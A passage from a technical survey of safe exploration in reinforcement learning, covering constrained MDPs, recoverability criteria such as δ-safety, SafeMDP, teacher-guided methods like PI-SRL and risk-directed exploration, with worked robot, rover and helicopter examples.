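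*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent knows one policy that meets the safety limit with some margin. The agent is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. It considers only policies that would meet the limit even if costs were as high as its data allow, and picks the one with the highest reward its data allow. At first, there may be no policy that passes this test, so the agent uses the known safe one until it has enough data.

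A simplified version for the warehouse shows how this allows cautious exploration. The robot knows that the variable route cannot destroy it but knows nothing about the ledge, so it assumes the worst, that every crossing ends in a fall. With ω = 0.005, it can cross on one trip in 200, chosen at random. After ten safe crossings, a fall probability above about 26% is unlikely, so the robot can cross on about one trip in 52. As the data accumulate, the share of ledge trips rises towards one half. The robust robot of the earlier section never crossed the ledge without outside data, whereas a limit above zero allows a few trials.

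With high probability, the method stays within the limit in every episode. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of K, the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. According to Kitamura and colleagues, earlier work had already achieved this for discrete MDPs by solving a linear program with the optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs. They extend this result to problems with too many states to list, where rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a set of features. The best earlier algorithm for such problems could exceed the limit, and its computing time grew as K to the power of the episode length, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps.

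The bound on regret is inversely proportional to the safety margin of the known policy, so learning is slow when that policy is barely safe. "Zero violation" means that the expected total in each episode stays within the limit, though the actual total may exceed it. With ω = 0.005, a robot could meet the limit in all of 10,000 episodes and still crash about fifty times.

Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study a stricter limit for a learner that knows less at the start. The average cost of each action must stay below a threshold at every step, and low costs elsewhere cannot make up for an excess. In the warehouse, a threshold of 0.005 would rule out the ledge, which has an average cost of 0.01, and therefore also the mixture. An action is also unsafe if it might lead to a state with no safe action left. A robot may therefore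 have to avoid a harmless corridor whose only exit is over the ledge, which is similar to the constraints on getting back.

Zuo and colleagues assume that a safe policy exists from the starting state, but their agent doesn't need to know it. The agent can't avoid every violation, because its first action might be unsafe, so they bound the total amount by which costs exceed the threshold over K episodes. This bound grows roughly with the square root of K, so it increases about tenfold when there are a hundred times as many episodes. If every unsafe cost exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the total grows much more slowly, at worst as a power of log K.

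Zuo and colleagues also find that safety limits can make learning easier. A limit that rules out actions with unpredictable results may leave only policies whose returns vary little, which the agent can compare in fewer trials. But the agent must also learn which actions are unsafe, and this takes many trials when an action's cost is only just above the threshold or the action rarely leads to a dangerous state. The researchers prove a lower bound on regret that includes both effects, so no algorithm can avoid the trials needed to identify unsafe actions.

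## Exploring only where the agent can get back

Limiting the probability of disaster requires a list of error states. Another approach treats any exploration as safe if the agent can get back afterwards. Skiers follow this rule when they avoid a valley with no lift, even if the slope down is easy.

### States from which damage is certain

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) developed a method of this kind for industrial plants such as gas turbines. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. A state is critical if the agent can still avoid fatal transitions but has at least one action that is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. The agent must start in a safe state and never enter a supercritical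 one.

Their simulated turbine shows why the current reward is a poor warning of danger. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the strength h of a humming that can damage the turbine. At each step the agent keeps the fuel level or changes it by 0.05, and h is then multiplied by 2f, so the humming grows whenever f is above 0.5. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and the threshold τ is −1. At f = 0.9 and h = 3, the reward is 2.92, far above the threshold. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step, h grows to 5.1, 8.16 and then 12.24, and the third reward is −3.6. Any other choice makes the humming grow faster, so the state is already supercritical.

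To avoid such states, the agent uses a backup policy and a safety function. The backup policy leads it from critical states back to safe ones. The safety function estimates the lowest single reward the agent would get if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. If the plant already has a safe controller, that can be the backup policy. Otherwise the agent can learn one from data:

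Q_min(s, a) = min over possible outcomes (r, s′) of min [ r, max Q_min(s′, a′) ]

This equation uses the worst single reward, rather than the worst total reward as in Heger's criterion, so high rewards at other times can't make up for a fatal transition.

The agent explores outwards in levels. The starting state has level 0, and a new state that the agent finds by trying an action is one level above the state where it tried the action. The agent tries every action that looks safe at one level before it moves to the next. If it reaches an unfamiliar state, it switches to the backup policy.

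In two simulated experiments, the agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition. One experiment used a ready-made controller as the backup policy, and the other used a policy learned from 324 recorded transitions. The learned policy was less safe, so the agent ruled out more actions than necessary and explored less. In both cases, the better of two learning methods produced a policy from the data with an average reward of 1.166, matching the best possible.

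The simulated turbine has no randomness, however, and the safety function is only an estimate. Hans and colleagues leave the size of its errors an open question. Moldovan and Abbeel object that the method relies on a best estimate of the dynamics and ignores its uncertainty. The definitions are also very strict, because an action counts as fatal if it has any chance of causing damage. If every action carries some remote risk, every state is supercritical and the agent has no safe place to start.

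### Environments that forgive mistakes

Ryabko and Hutter's *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) is a theoretical study of when an agent can achieve the best long-run average reward without knowing which of many possible environments it is in. Traps, where a mistake cannot be undone, can make this impossible. In an example from Brafman and Tennenholtz, an agent may ruin its prospects with its first action.

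They call an environment recoverable if the agent can still achieve the best long-run average reward whatever has happened so far. Their main result uses a stronger condition, which also limits how much reward the agent loses while recovering. After k steps of arbitrary behavior, this loss must grow more slowly than k, so it becomes negligible relative to k. For example, recovering from 10,000 bad steps might lose the agent 100 steps' worth of reward. If every environment in a countable family meets this condition, a single agent can achieve the best long-run average in all of them.

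An environment where a helicopter can crash is not recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require recoverability of the agent's policy instead of the environment, so the agent explores only the part of the world where it can reverse its mistakes.

### A way back with probability δ

If the agent had to be certain of preserving ergodicity (the ability to get from any state to any other), it could do almost nothing, because there is almost always a tiny chance of a breakdown. Moldovan and Abbeel instead let the designer set a safety level δ, such as 0.98.

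Their definition imagines that somebody may call the agent back at any moment, perhaps because fuel is running low. The agent starts from a home state, s₀, and explores with an outbound policy. After each step, the experiment continues with probability γ, and otherwise the recall comes. With γ = 0.999, the agent explores for about 1,000 steps on average. At the recall time T, it is in some state s_T and switches to a homeward policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a homeward policy for which

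E[ probability of getting from s_T to s₀ ] ≥ δ

The average covers chance during the run and also the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the environment.

In the warehouse, a blocked corridor doesn't damage the robot, so it has a 100% chance of getting back from the variable route, compared with 99% from the fast route. The criterion can distinguish the harmless route from the one that could destroy the robot, which neither minimax nor variance could do. But a robot that considers every fall probability equally likely estimates only a 50% chance of surviving the ledge. If δ is above 0.5, it has to learn something about the ledge before stepping onto it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow beliefs in which neighboring states are related, so that the agent can learn about a place from a distance.

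In a 2011 workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel considered two other definitions of safety. One requires the expected reward to stay above a minimum, which would suit a chemical plant that must cover its costs while experimenting. The other requires the agent to stay within a set of states that an expert has listed. For example, an experienced pilot can name the positions and speeds from which a helicopter would land safely with its controls shut down. Requiring that the agent can get back is more general, because it needs neither a good initial policy nor a list of safe states.

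### Simpler definitions that fail

Safety has to be a property of the whole policy, so forbidding certain states and actions is not enough. Suppose a robot can inspect a loose floor panel, with a 10% chance of falling through each time. A policy that inspects it once leaves a 90% chance of getting back, while one that inspects it twenty times leaves a 12% chance. Both policies use the same square and the same action, so neither the square nor the action can be labeled safe or unsafe by itself. In Moldovan and Abbeel's own example, one policy is safe at level 0.8, and another that uses the same action ends in an inescapable state with certainty.

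The definition of δ-safety requires that the same return policy be used in every plausible version of the world. Requiring only that each version contain some way back would be too weak. Suppose a robot is considering entering a pit with two exits, one leading home and the other down a shaft, and it believes either exit is equally likely to be the one that leads home. The pit would pass the weaker test because there is a way home in both cases, but the robot doesn't know which exit to take and would have a 50% chance of being lost.

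Planning with average dynamics fails for a different reason. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. Under the average dynamics, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so a robot that plans with them calculates a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten attempts. The true chance is 50%, because if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

### Why the exact problem is hard

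Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their proof, in the appendix, starts from a standard hard problem in logic. A formula consists of many clauses, each with three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause.

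The proof turns the formula into a journey. Between a distant outpost and home there is one checkpoint for each clause, with three doors. A door opens only if its condition holds, and the robot considers every assignment equally likely. Suppose it goes straight from home to the outpost and waits there to be recalled. It has some chance of getting back only if at least one assignment opens a door at every checkpoint, which is the same as the formula having a solution. An efficient test for safety would therefore solve the logic problem too. (The published construction also lets the robot stay at home, which is trivially safe. Strictly, it shows that checking a given policy is hard, and the theorem as stated follows if the robot has to leave.)

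### A lower bound the agent can compute

Since the exact constraint is intractable, the agent uses a stricter one that it can compute. Consider one action that may lead to several states s′. Let P(s′) be the true but unknown transition probability, p(s′) its average under the agent's belief, and V(s′) the true probability of getting home from s′, which depends on the same unknown world. Then

E[P(s′)V(s′)] = p(s′)E[V(s′)] + E[(P(s′) − p(s′))V(s′)]

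The first term on the right is what the agent would calculate from average dynamics, and the second is the error in that calculation. In the door example, the robot is most likely to stay where it is in the world where the door never opens, and in that world it also has no chance of getting home.

The agent cannot easily compute the error, but it can bound it. V is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. If P − p is negative, multiplying it by V gives at least P − p, and if it is positive, the product is at least 0. Adding up over the possible next states gives a correction that is never positive:

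σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ]

If the agent plans with average dynamics and adds σ for every action, the result is never higher than the true probability of getting back. The conference version of the theorem has max instead of min, apparently a misprint, since the algorithm and the full version both have min.

Suppose a robot assigns an 80% probability to a step up being low enough to climb. If the step is low enough, every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, every attempt leaves the robot where it is. The table shows how the correction arises.

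| World | Belief | P − p for succeeding | P − p for staying | Contribution to σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step is low enough | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.8 × −0.2 = −0.16 |
| Step is too high | 0.2 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 × −0.8 = −0.16 |

Each attempt therefore carries a penalty of 0.32. If home is just above the step, the estimated chance v of getting back satisfies v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2v, so v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, and the average dynamics without the correction would give 1. The bound puts the chance of failure at 40%, twice the true 20%.

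If the robot instead knew that its wheels slip on one attempt in five, P would equal p and the correction would be zero. The robot could try again, and v would be 1. The correction thus penalizes parameter uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

With this bound, Moldovan and Abbeel can split the problem into two steps. The agent first solves an ordinary MDP for the best way home from every state:

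v(s) = max over a of [ σ(s, a) + Σ p(s′) v(s′) ], with v(s₀) = 1

It can do this before choosing where to explore, because a better way home never makes exploration worse. It then looks for the outbound policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to

E Σ γᵗ [ (1 − γ) v(s_t) + γ σ(s_t, a_t) ] ≥ δ

The factor (1 − γ)γᵗ is the probability that the recall comes after exactly t steps, and the σ term corrects for uncertainty on the way out. The problem is a constrained MDP, which the agent solves with the linear program described earlier. The bonus can come from R-max or most other exploration methods.

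The solution is usually a randomized policy, which sometimes made the agent wander in tests. The agent therefore takes the safest action that has nonzero probability under the policy. It then observes the result, updates its belief and plans again, with its current state as the new home.

Because the home state moves, the guarantee covers one step at a time. If the agent were certain to be able to undo each step, it could always return to the original start. But at δ = 0.98, each step may carry a 2% risk that the agent can't get back, and after a hundred such steps its chance of returning all the way could be only 13%.

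### Grid worlds and Mars

The first experiments used grids in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can move down any number of levels at once but can climb only one, so it can't return from a drop of two or more levels unless there is another way up. It sees the heights of all the squares around it, and its bonus depends on how many unseen squares a move would reveal.

On one map, the safe explorer uncovered everything, while an R-max explorer with the same bonus got stuck partway. On another, the safe explorer at first avoided a move because the squares seen so far offered no way back, but made it after seeing more of the map. On a third, the explorer could get back from a move for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square. It avoided the move at δ = 1 and made it at δ = 0.6 or below, as the calculation above predicts. On randomly generated grids, the safety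 constraint increased the share of squares explored.

The Mars experiment simulated a rover on a real height map of a 2 km by 1 km area, divided into a 50 by 100 grid of 20-meter squares. Between neighboring squares, the rover could descend up to 20 meters (a 45-degree slope) but climb at most 1.75 meters (a 5-degree slope). It started with satellite measurements, accurate to about a quarter of a meter, and measured nearby heights much more precisely. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table shows each explorer's average planning time per step and how much it reduced uncertainty about the heights, measured as a reduction in entropy.

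| Explorer | Entropy reduction | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 |
| Safe, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 |
| Safe, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 |

Even the most cautious explorer in the table learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained explorer, which soon drove into a crater and stayed there for the rest of the run. When some mistakes can't be undone, a little caution lets an agent learn more. An explorer that applied the 0.98 limit to average dynamics, without the correction, did as badly as the unconstrained explorer.

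The results come from a single area, so they don't show that 0.70 is generally a good setting. A lower δ gives the rover more places to look but also more ways to get stuck, and at δ = 0 the second effect clearly outweighed the first. At δ = 1, safe exploration of this terrain was impossible. The planning times seem acceptable for a rover that needs more than 15 minutes to drive 20 meters, though its onboard computer would probably be slower than the one in the experiment.

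### Replacing the linear program with smoothness

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) objects that solving a large linear program at every step is computationally demanding even for small problems. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, avoids this by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. The agent is uncertain only about each state's safety value r(s), and it must visit only states where r(s) is at least a threshold h.

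An agent that knows nothing about r cannot explore safely, because any new state might be deadly. SafeMDP therefore makes two further assumptions. The agent starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe and can move between, and r changes by at most L per meter. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from measurements nearby, gives each state a lower confidence bound l(s). The agent can then certify a new state s from a known one s′ if

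l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

For example, if l(s′) = 3, h = 2 and L = 0.5, every state within 2 meters of s′ is safe. If L were 2, the agent could certify only the states within half a meter, so exploration is slower when safety can change sharply over a short distance.

The agent may enter a certified state only if it can reach that state from the current safe set and can then return to the set through certified states only. Among the states that meet both conditions, the agent identifies those where a measurement might enlarge the safe set, takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain one, and measures there. Checking the two conditions requires only graph searches.

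Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. This guarantee is stronger than Moldovan and Abbeel's because it covers the entire exploration rather than each step separately. However, it requires stronger assumptions, including that each move has a known result, so it doesn't apply if the rover may skid.

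The test of SafeMDP used a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars, divided into 1-meter squares. A failed climb could damage the rover, whereas it was harmless in Moldovan and Abbeel's model. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was 25 degrees. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action.

Leaving out parts of the method showed what each contributed. An explorer that respected the slope limit but didn't check whether it could get back soon got stuck. One that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A third was safe but covered only a small area because it didn't look for measurements that would enlarge the safe set.

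Turchetta and colleagues replaced the theorem's margins, which would have made the rover very cautious, with a fixed lower bound about 1.4 standard deviations below the predicted value. The run therefore did not strictly test the theorem. A Gaussian quantity falls below such a bound about 8% of the time, so the 5 degrees between the threshold and the real limit probably helped. They also had to tune the statistical model to get both safety and good coverage, and this tuning would be harder on unmapped terrain.

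### Later work on finite problems

SafeMDP tries to map the whole safe region, even if the agent doesn't need most of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) introduced GoOSE, which explores only as needed to reach a chosen goal. In one comparison it needed 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) added reward. Its agent first explores safely, then optimizes its return within the safe region. The paper bounds the number of samples needed to get close to the best policy while remaining safe with high probability.

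*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) criticizes SafeMDP and GoOSE for neglecting random transitions, such as a rover skidding on sand. Its agent knows the probabilities of each move's outcomes but not which states are safe. It may enter a state only if it is sure it can return to the starting set through safe states, whatever the random outcomes. A square beside a cliff may therefore be off limits even if it is safe to stand on, because the rover could skid over the edge when leaving.

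Another obstacle is that the computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take about eight times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ. In a finite MDP, the agent can keep two running totals for each state, one of the weighted measurements and one of the weights. If a square has measurements of 4 with weight 1 and 1 with weight 0.5, the totals are 4.5 and 1.5, and the estimate is their ratio, 3. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby squares, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has.

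The margin of error around the estimate is Lλ plus a term for measurement noise. More data shrinks the noise term but not Lλ, so with L = 0.5 per meter and λ = 2 meters, the margin never falls below 1. A smaller λ reduces the margin, but each measurement then covers fewer squares. Murali and colleagues prove that their agent stays safe at every step with high probability if L is correct and moves have known results. They report that it found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without a safety violation.

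*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines Q-learning with an estimate of whether an action is reversible and a mechanism for undoing poor decisions. Undoing can help only if something can restore the earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible for a damaged machine. In tests with neural networks, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found that this method and several others fell into an irreversible trap more often as the environment became less forgiving.

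*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes theoretical work on irreversible harm as limited. It notes that earlier results for agents with no outside help and no prior over environments assume that the agent knows a safe policy from the start, observes the safety costs and is periodically reset. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove the need for resets by letting the agent consult a mentor. They prove that the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of time steps.

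## Using teachers, demonstrations and risk estimates to guide exploration

An agent that consults a mentor can learn about a danger without testing it. Many researchers have used such outside knowledge to guide an agent's exploration while keeping expected return as the objective. The idea of a program that takes advice goes back to John McCarthy in 1959.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* gives the main argument for outside help, which is that an agent with no prior knowledge has to enter a harmful state before it can label it as harmful.

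This is hard to dispute if the agent starts with no knowledge. Turchetta and colleagues avoid the problem for their rover by assuming that safety changes gradually with distance, and Moldovan and Abbeel's rover can see a drop before driving over it. But people supplied that assumption and those sensors, so they are outside knowledge too. The designer still has to decide what form the help should take and how long it should last.

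### Starting values and seeded policies

In the simplest approach, the designer fills the Q-table with informed values instead of zeros before learning starts. Suppose the entry for stepping off the ledge starts at −100 and the others start at 0. A robot that always takes the highest entry will not step off, and a softmax robot with T = 2 almost never will. An ε-greedy robot will still step off occasionally, because its random moves don't depend on the table. García and Fernández report that Song and colleagues (2012) drastically reduced collisions with obstacles in grid worlds by choosing good starting values.

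Driessens and Džeroski (2004) recorded human demonstrations and used regression to fit a partial Q-function to them, which gave the agent its starting values. The agent then continued with softmax exploration. They also mixed episodes run by a teacher with the agent's own, which made it easier for the regression to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Martín H. and de Lope won the helicopter task in the 2009 reinforcement learning competition with an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of neural-network policies and produces new ones by altering and combining them. They included copies of several crash-free teachers in the first population and allowed only slight changes from one generation to the next. The teachers came from special training before the competition, so it is unclear how well the approach would carry over to other tasks.

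This kind of help ends when learning begins. If the agent reaches a state that the starting values don't cover, it has no information about what to do there. A false warning can also last forever. If the designer gives a harmless corridor a value of −100, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will never enter the corridor and learn that it is harmless.

### Learning a model from demonstrations

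Demonstrations can also teach the agent how its actions affect the world. García and Fernández describe a method that Abbeel and colleagues applied to helicopters. First, a teacher performs the task while the agent records the states and actions. The agent then fits a model of the dynamics to all the recordings so far and computes a near-optimal policy for that model. Finally, it tries the policy on the real machine. Most of the trial and error takes place inside the model, where a crash does no damage.

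Abbeel and Ng (2005) argued that an agent with a demonstration needs no separate exploration policy. Algorithms such as E³ steer the agent towards states it knows little about, which could easily crash a helicopter. Abbeel and Ng's agent instead always follows the policy that performs best in its model.

Suppose the teacher's flights earn a reward of 80, as the model predicts, but the model predicts 95 for a tighter turn. The agent tries the turn. If the turn earns about 95, the agent has improved on the teacher. If it earns only 60, the helicopter must have passed through states where the model is wrong, and the new recording helps correct the model. In a finite MDP the number of such corrections is limited, so the agent eventually performs about as well as the teacher or better.

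This removes the most reckless kind of exploration but doesn't rule out a crash. The turn may have earned only 60 because the helicopter hit the ground, and under the argument, that flight still counts as one more useful recording. The guarantee is also relative to the teacher, so if the model wrongly predicts 70 for the turn, the agent may never try it, however good it is. García and Fernández note that learners of this kind can outperform their teachers but are still heavily limited by the quality of the demonstrations. The agent also needs some way to act in states that no demonstration covers.

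### Asking for help

Clouse (1997) kept the teacher available throughout learning and let the agent decide when to ask. The teacher replies with the action it would take, and the agent performs that action and learns from the result as if it had chosen the action itself. The agent asks either on a fixed share of its steps or, under a second rule, when it is uncertain, which Clouse took to mean that the highest and lowest Q-values in the current state are close together.

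García and Fernández object that similar Q-values are a poor sign of uncertainty in a maze. Suppose each move has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the robot is 20 moves from the exit. The right move has a Q-value of −20, and a wrong move that the robot can reverse on the next step has a Q-value of −22 because it adds two moves. This gap of 2 remains even when the robot knows the maze perfectly, so a robot that asks for help whenever the gap is below 3 will keep asking.

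The rule can also fail by letting the robot take a dangerous action without asking. Suppose all entries start at 20, and the robot has learned that the steady route is worth 8 but has never tried the ledge. The gap is 12, so the robot counts as certain and steps onto the ledge.

### PI-SRL: asking when a state is unfamiliar

A better reason for the agent to ask for help is that it has never been in a similar situation. Hailu and Sommer (1998) built a robot controller that asked its teacher for help whenever a new state was too far from every state it had stored. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2012, García and Fernández developed a fuller method called policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning (PI-SRL).

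PI-SRL is designed for tasks in which each state is a set of continuous measurements, such as positions and speeds, so the agent can't list every state in a table. It keeps a case base instead. Each case consists of a state sᵢ that the agent has met, an action for that state and an estimate of the state's value. In a new state s, the agent looks up the nearest case and measures the distance d(s, sᵢ) to it. The risk function is a step:

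risk(s) = 0 if the distance to the nearest case is less than θ, and 1 otherwise

The threshold θ is the average distance between successive states when the teacher performs the task. If a teacher's run has steps of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 meters, θ is 0.5. A robot 0.3 meters from its nearest case then has a risk of 0, and at 0.7 meters it has a risk of 1. This risk measures how unfamiliar a state is, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's is the probability of a disaster. It can therefore be 1 in a harmless state, or 0 in a familiar state right beside a cliff.

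In the first phase, the agent learns to copy the teacher. It starts with an empty case base and hands control to the teacher in every unknown state, storing the teacher's action as a new case. In known states it uses the stored action. If the case base gets too large, the agent deletes the cases it uses least.

Storing everything the teacher does worked badly for a simulated helicopter. After 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases, a policy that copied them still crashed continually. The nearest stored action is always slightly wrong, and the errors add up until the helicopter is in a situation the teacher never met. PI-SRL worked with about 50,000 cases, probably because the learner does some of the flying during the first phase, so the teacher can supply actions for the states the learner's own errors lead to.

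In the second phase, the agent tries to improve on its copy. Each episode works as follows:

1. The agent finds the case nearest to its current state.

2. If the risk is 0, it takes the stored action plus a small random change. The change comes from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

3. If the risk is 1, the teacher takes over until the agent is back in a known state. The teacher plays much the same role here as Hans and colleagues' backup policy.

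4. If the episode's total reward is within 5% of the best so far, the agent updates its case base. It adds the states in which the teacher took over. It also replaces a stored action with the altered one if the temporal-difference error was positive, meaning that things went better than expected.

The designer controls the level of risk through σ. At σ = 0 the agent tries no new actions of its own, and larger values take it further from what it has learned. García and Fernández suggest starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is high. The designer may therefore find out that σ is too large only after the damage has occurred.

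Another weakness of the method's last step is that the agent usually discards episodes that end in a crash, because they earn too little, and so leaves the case base unchanged. Suppose random changes lead the warehouse robot onto the ledge, where it earns 12 instead of 8, and it stores the new route after crossing successfully. If it later falls, it discards that episode, and a replacement robot with the same case base will take the ledge again.

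### Results on four tasks

All four tests of the method were in simulation. In one, the agent runs a company for 52 rounds against five programmed competitors. The table shows the average return per episode for each teacher and for its copy after the first phase.

| Task | What counts as a failure | Teacher | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | Hitting a wall or an obstacle | 4.75 | About the same |
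| Pole balancing | The pole tilts over 12° or the cart leaves the track | 9,292 | 9,230 |
| Helicopter hovering | A crash | −78,036 | −85,130 |
| Running a company | Bankruptcy | €5.24 million | €4.02 million |

In the second phase of the parking task, the best value of σ was 0.09. The agent earned a total reward of 3,053 over 500 trials, or about 6.1 per trial, which is 29% more than the teacher. It also collided with something in an average of 78.8 trials, or nearly one in six. With σ a hundred times smaller, it had no collisions but improved only slightly on its copy of the teacher's behavior. With σ ten times larger, it had far more collisions and a lower return. The teacher always drove the long way around an obstacle, while the high-σ agent found a shorter path on the other side and eventually forgot the teacher's path.

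The helicopter results are more encouraging. With σ = 0.0009, the agent never crashed in 5,000 episodes and had a total return of −180.1 million, or about −36,000 per episode, less than half the teacher's loss. With σ = 0.009, the average loss fell to about 15,100, but the agent sometimes crashed. The 2009 winners' method had a slightly lower average loss, about 14,300, but crashed significantly more often. Its crashes all came early in learning, while PI-SRL's came later.

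On the pole task, the high-σ runs had 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the last 8,000, so the failure rate more than halved. The reward favored an upright pole and a centered cart, which moved the known states away from the failure states. On the company-management task, the agent never went bankrupt at the lower values of σ. It earned its highest total, 6,694 over 100 episodes (the paper gives no unit), at a higher σ that led to a few bankruptcies.

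García and Fernández also ran an adapted version of Geibel and Wysotzki's method on all four tasks. It started from the same case base but had to learn the probability of failure from its own failures. This took until about episode 3,000 on the helicopter task and episode 6,000 on the pole task. The company task produced too few bankruptcies for the method to learn this probability at all. These results support the argument that an agent has to enter bad states to identify them. They are less conclusive about which method is better, because García and Fernández adapted the competing method to continuous actions themselves.

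PI-SRL was less safe when it started from a poor policy. When the initial helicopter policy crashed occasionally, the agent still learned a near-optimal policy but crashed more often while learning. When the initial policy crashed in nearly every episode, the agent improved somewhat and then stopped improving at a mediocre level.

A good copy also depends on conditions staying the same. The parking agent learned its copy while its steering had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. When García and Fernández raised this to 0.3, the agent kept hitting the wall even with no exploratory noise added to its actions (σ = 0).

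### Why the step became a slope

With a step-shaped risk function, the agent gets no help until it passes θ. García and Fernández acknowledge that this may be too late, since a helicopter already tilting badly may crash whatever the teacher does. In a 2013 paper with colleagues, they replaced the step with an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of following the teacher, which rises as the agent gets further from its nearest case.

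For example, a curve could give the teacher control 5% of the time at half the threshold distance, 50% at the threshold and 95% at one and a half times the threshold. At 80% of the threshold distance, the teacher would have about a 23% chance of taking control at each step. An agent that spends ten steps there has a 93% chance of being helped at least once, whereas under the step function it would get no help.

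Even with the slope, distance can still be a poor warning. If the known region ends at the edge of a cliff, an agent that explores slightly beyond it will often fall. García and Fernández suggest giving the agent a way to detect known states that can lead directly to an error state.

### Teachers who interrupt

An agent that decides when to ask for help may fail to ask because it is confident in a wrong action. In another group of methods, the teacher watches the agent and decides when to step in. Clouse and Utgoff (1992) gave a person a simple interface for supplying an action whenever the learner seemed to need one. Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let the teacher interrupt at any point and type advice as if-then rules.

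Vidal and colleagues (2013) gave the teacher a wireless joystick. One button punishes the robot and hands control to the teacher, who moves the robot to a suitable place. A second button lets the robot continue learning. In the warehouse example, the teacher could press the first button as the robot nears the ledge, so the robot would learn, without falling, that approaching the ledge is bad.

Constant supervision takes a lot of a teacher's time. Walsh and colleagues (2011) reduced the work by having the teacher look only at the return of each episode and give a demonstration if it was too low. This can't prevent a crash, because the teacher sees the return only after the episode ends. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 proof is more promising for reducing supervision, since their agent needs its mentor less and less often.

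Human teachers may also be inconsistent. García and Fernández point out that teachers in these methods step in when they feel help is needed, with no rule for choosing the best moment. A supervisor might stop the robot three meters from the ledge in the morning but, when tired in the afternoon, only one meter from it. The robot and the teacher may also perceive different things. If the teacher can see a wet patch that the robot's camera can't detect, the robot may get opposite advice in states that look identical to it.

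### Estimating risk without a teacher

Some researchers tried to steer exploration with a risk estimate that the agent calculates for itself. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, left the Q-values unchanged and used the estimate only when choosing an action. Her measure combines unpredictability with low immediate reward:

Risk(s, a) = λ H(s, a) − (1 − λ) r̄(s, a) / M

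H is the entropy of the action's outcomes, which is zero if the result is certain and grows as the outcomes become harder to predict. The average immediate reward is r̄, and M is the largest absolute value of r̄ among the actions available in that state. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts. The agent then scores each action as

U(s, a) = w [1 − Risk(s, a)] + (1 − w) Q(s, a)

and applies softmax exploration to these scores instead of the Q-values. A higher w makes the agent pay more attention to risk.

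By Law's measure, the ledge is the least risky of the three routes in the example. If each route is a single action whose reward is its return, then with λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms the risk is −0.47 for the ledge (the fast route), −0.34 for the steady route and −0.07 for the variable route. The ledge has the highest average reward, and its entropy is low because the robot nearly always gets across. The robot therefore favors the ledge at every value of w. If a fall had a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the ledge would become the riskiest route, so the designer again has to choose a suitable penalty.

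Law tested the method on two cliff worlds with 400 squares, in which the reward is −1 for a fall and +1 for reaching the goal. When the agent had the true transition probabilities, moderate values of w gave better results during learning than ordinary softmax. At w = 1, the agent ignored the goal and wandered for tens of thousands of steps, and about 70% of its episodes ended when it slipped over the cliff.

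When the agent had to learn the probabilities itself, it needed about twice as many trials to reach the same performance. The policy it learned could be worse than the one from ordinary softmax when the cliff was near its path, but was still better when the cliff was further away.

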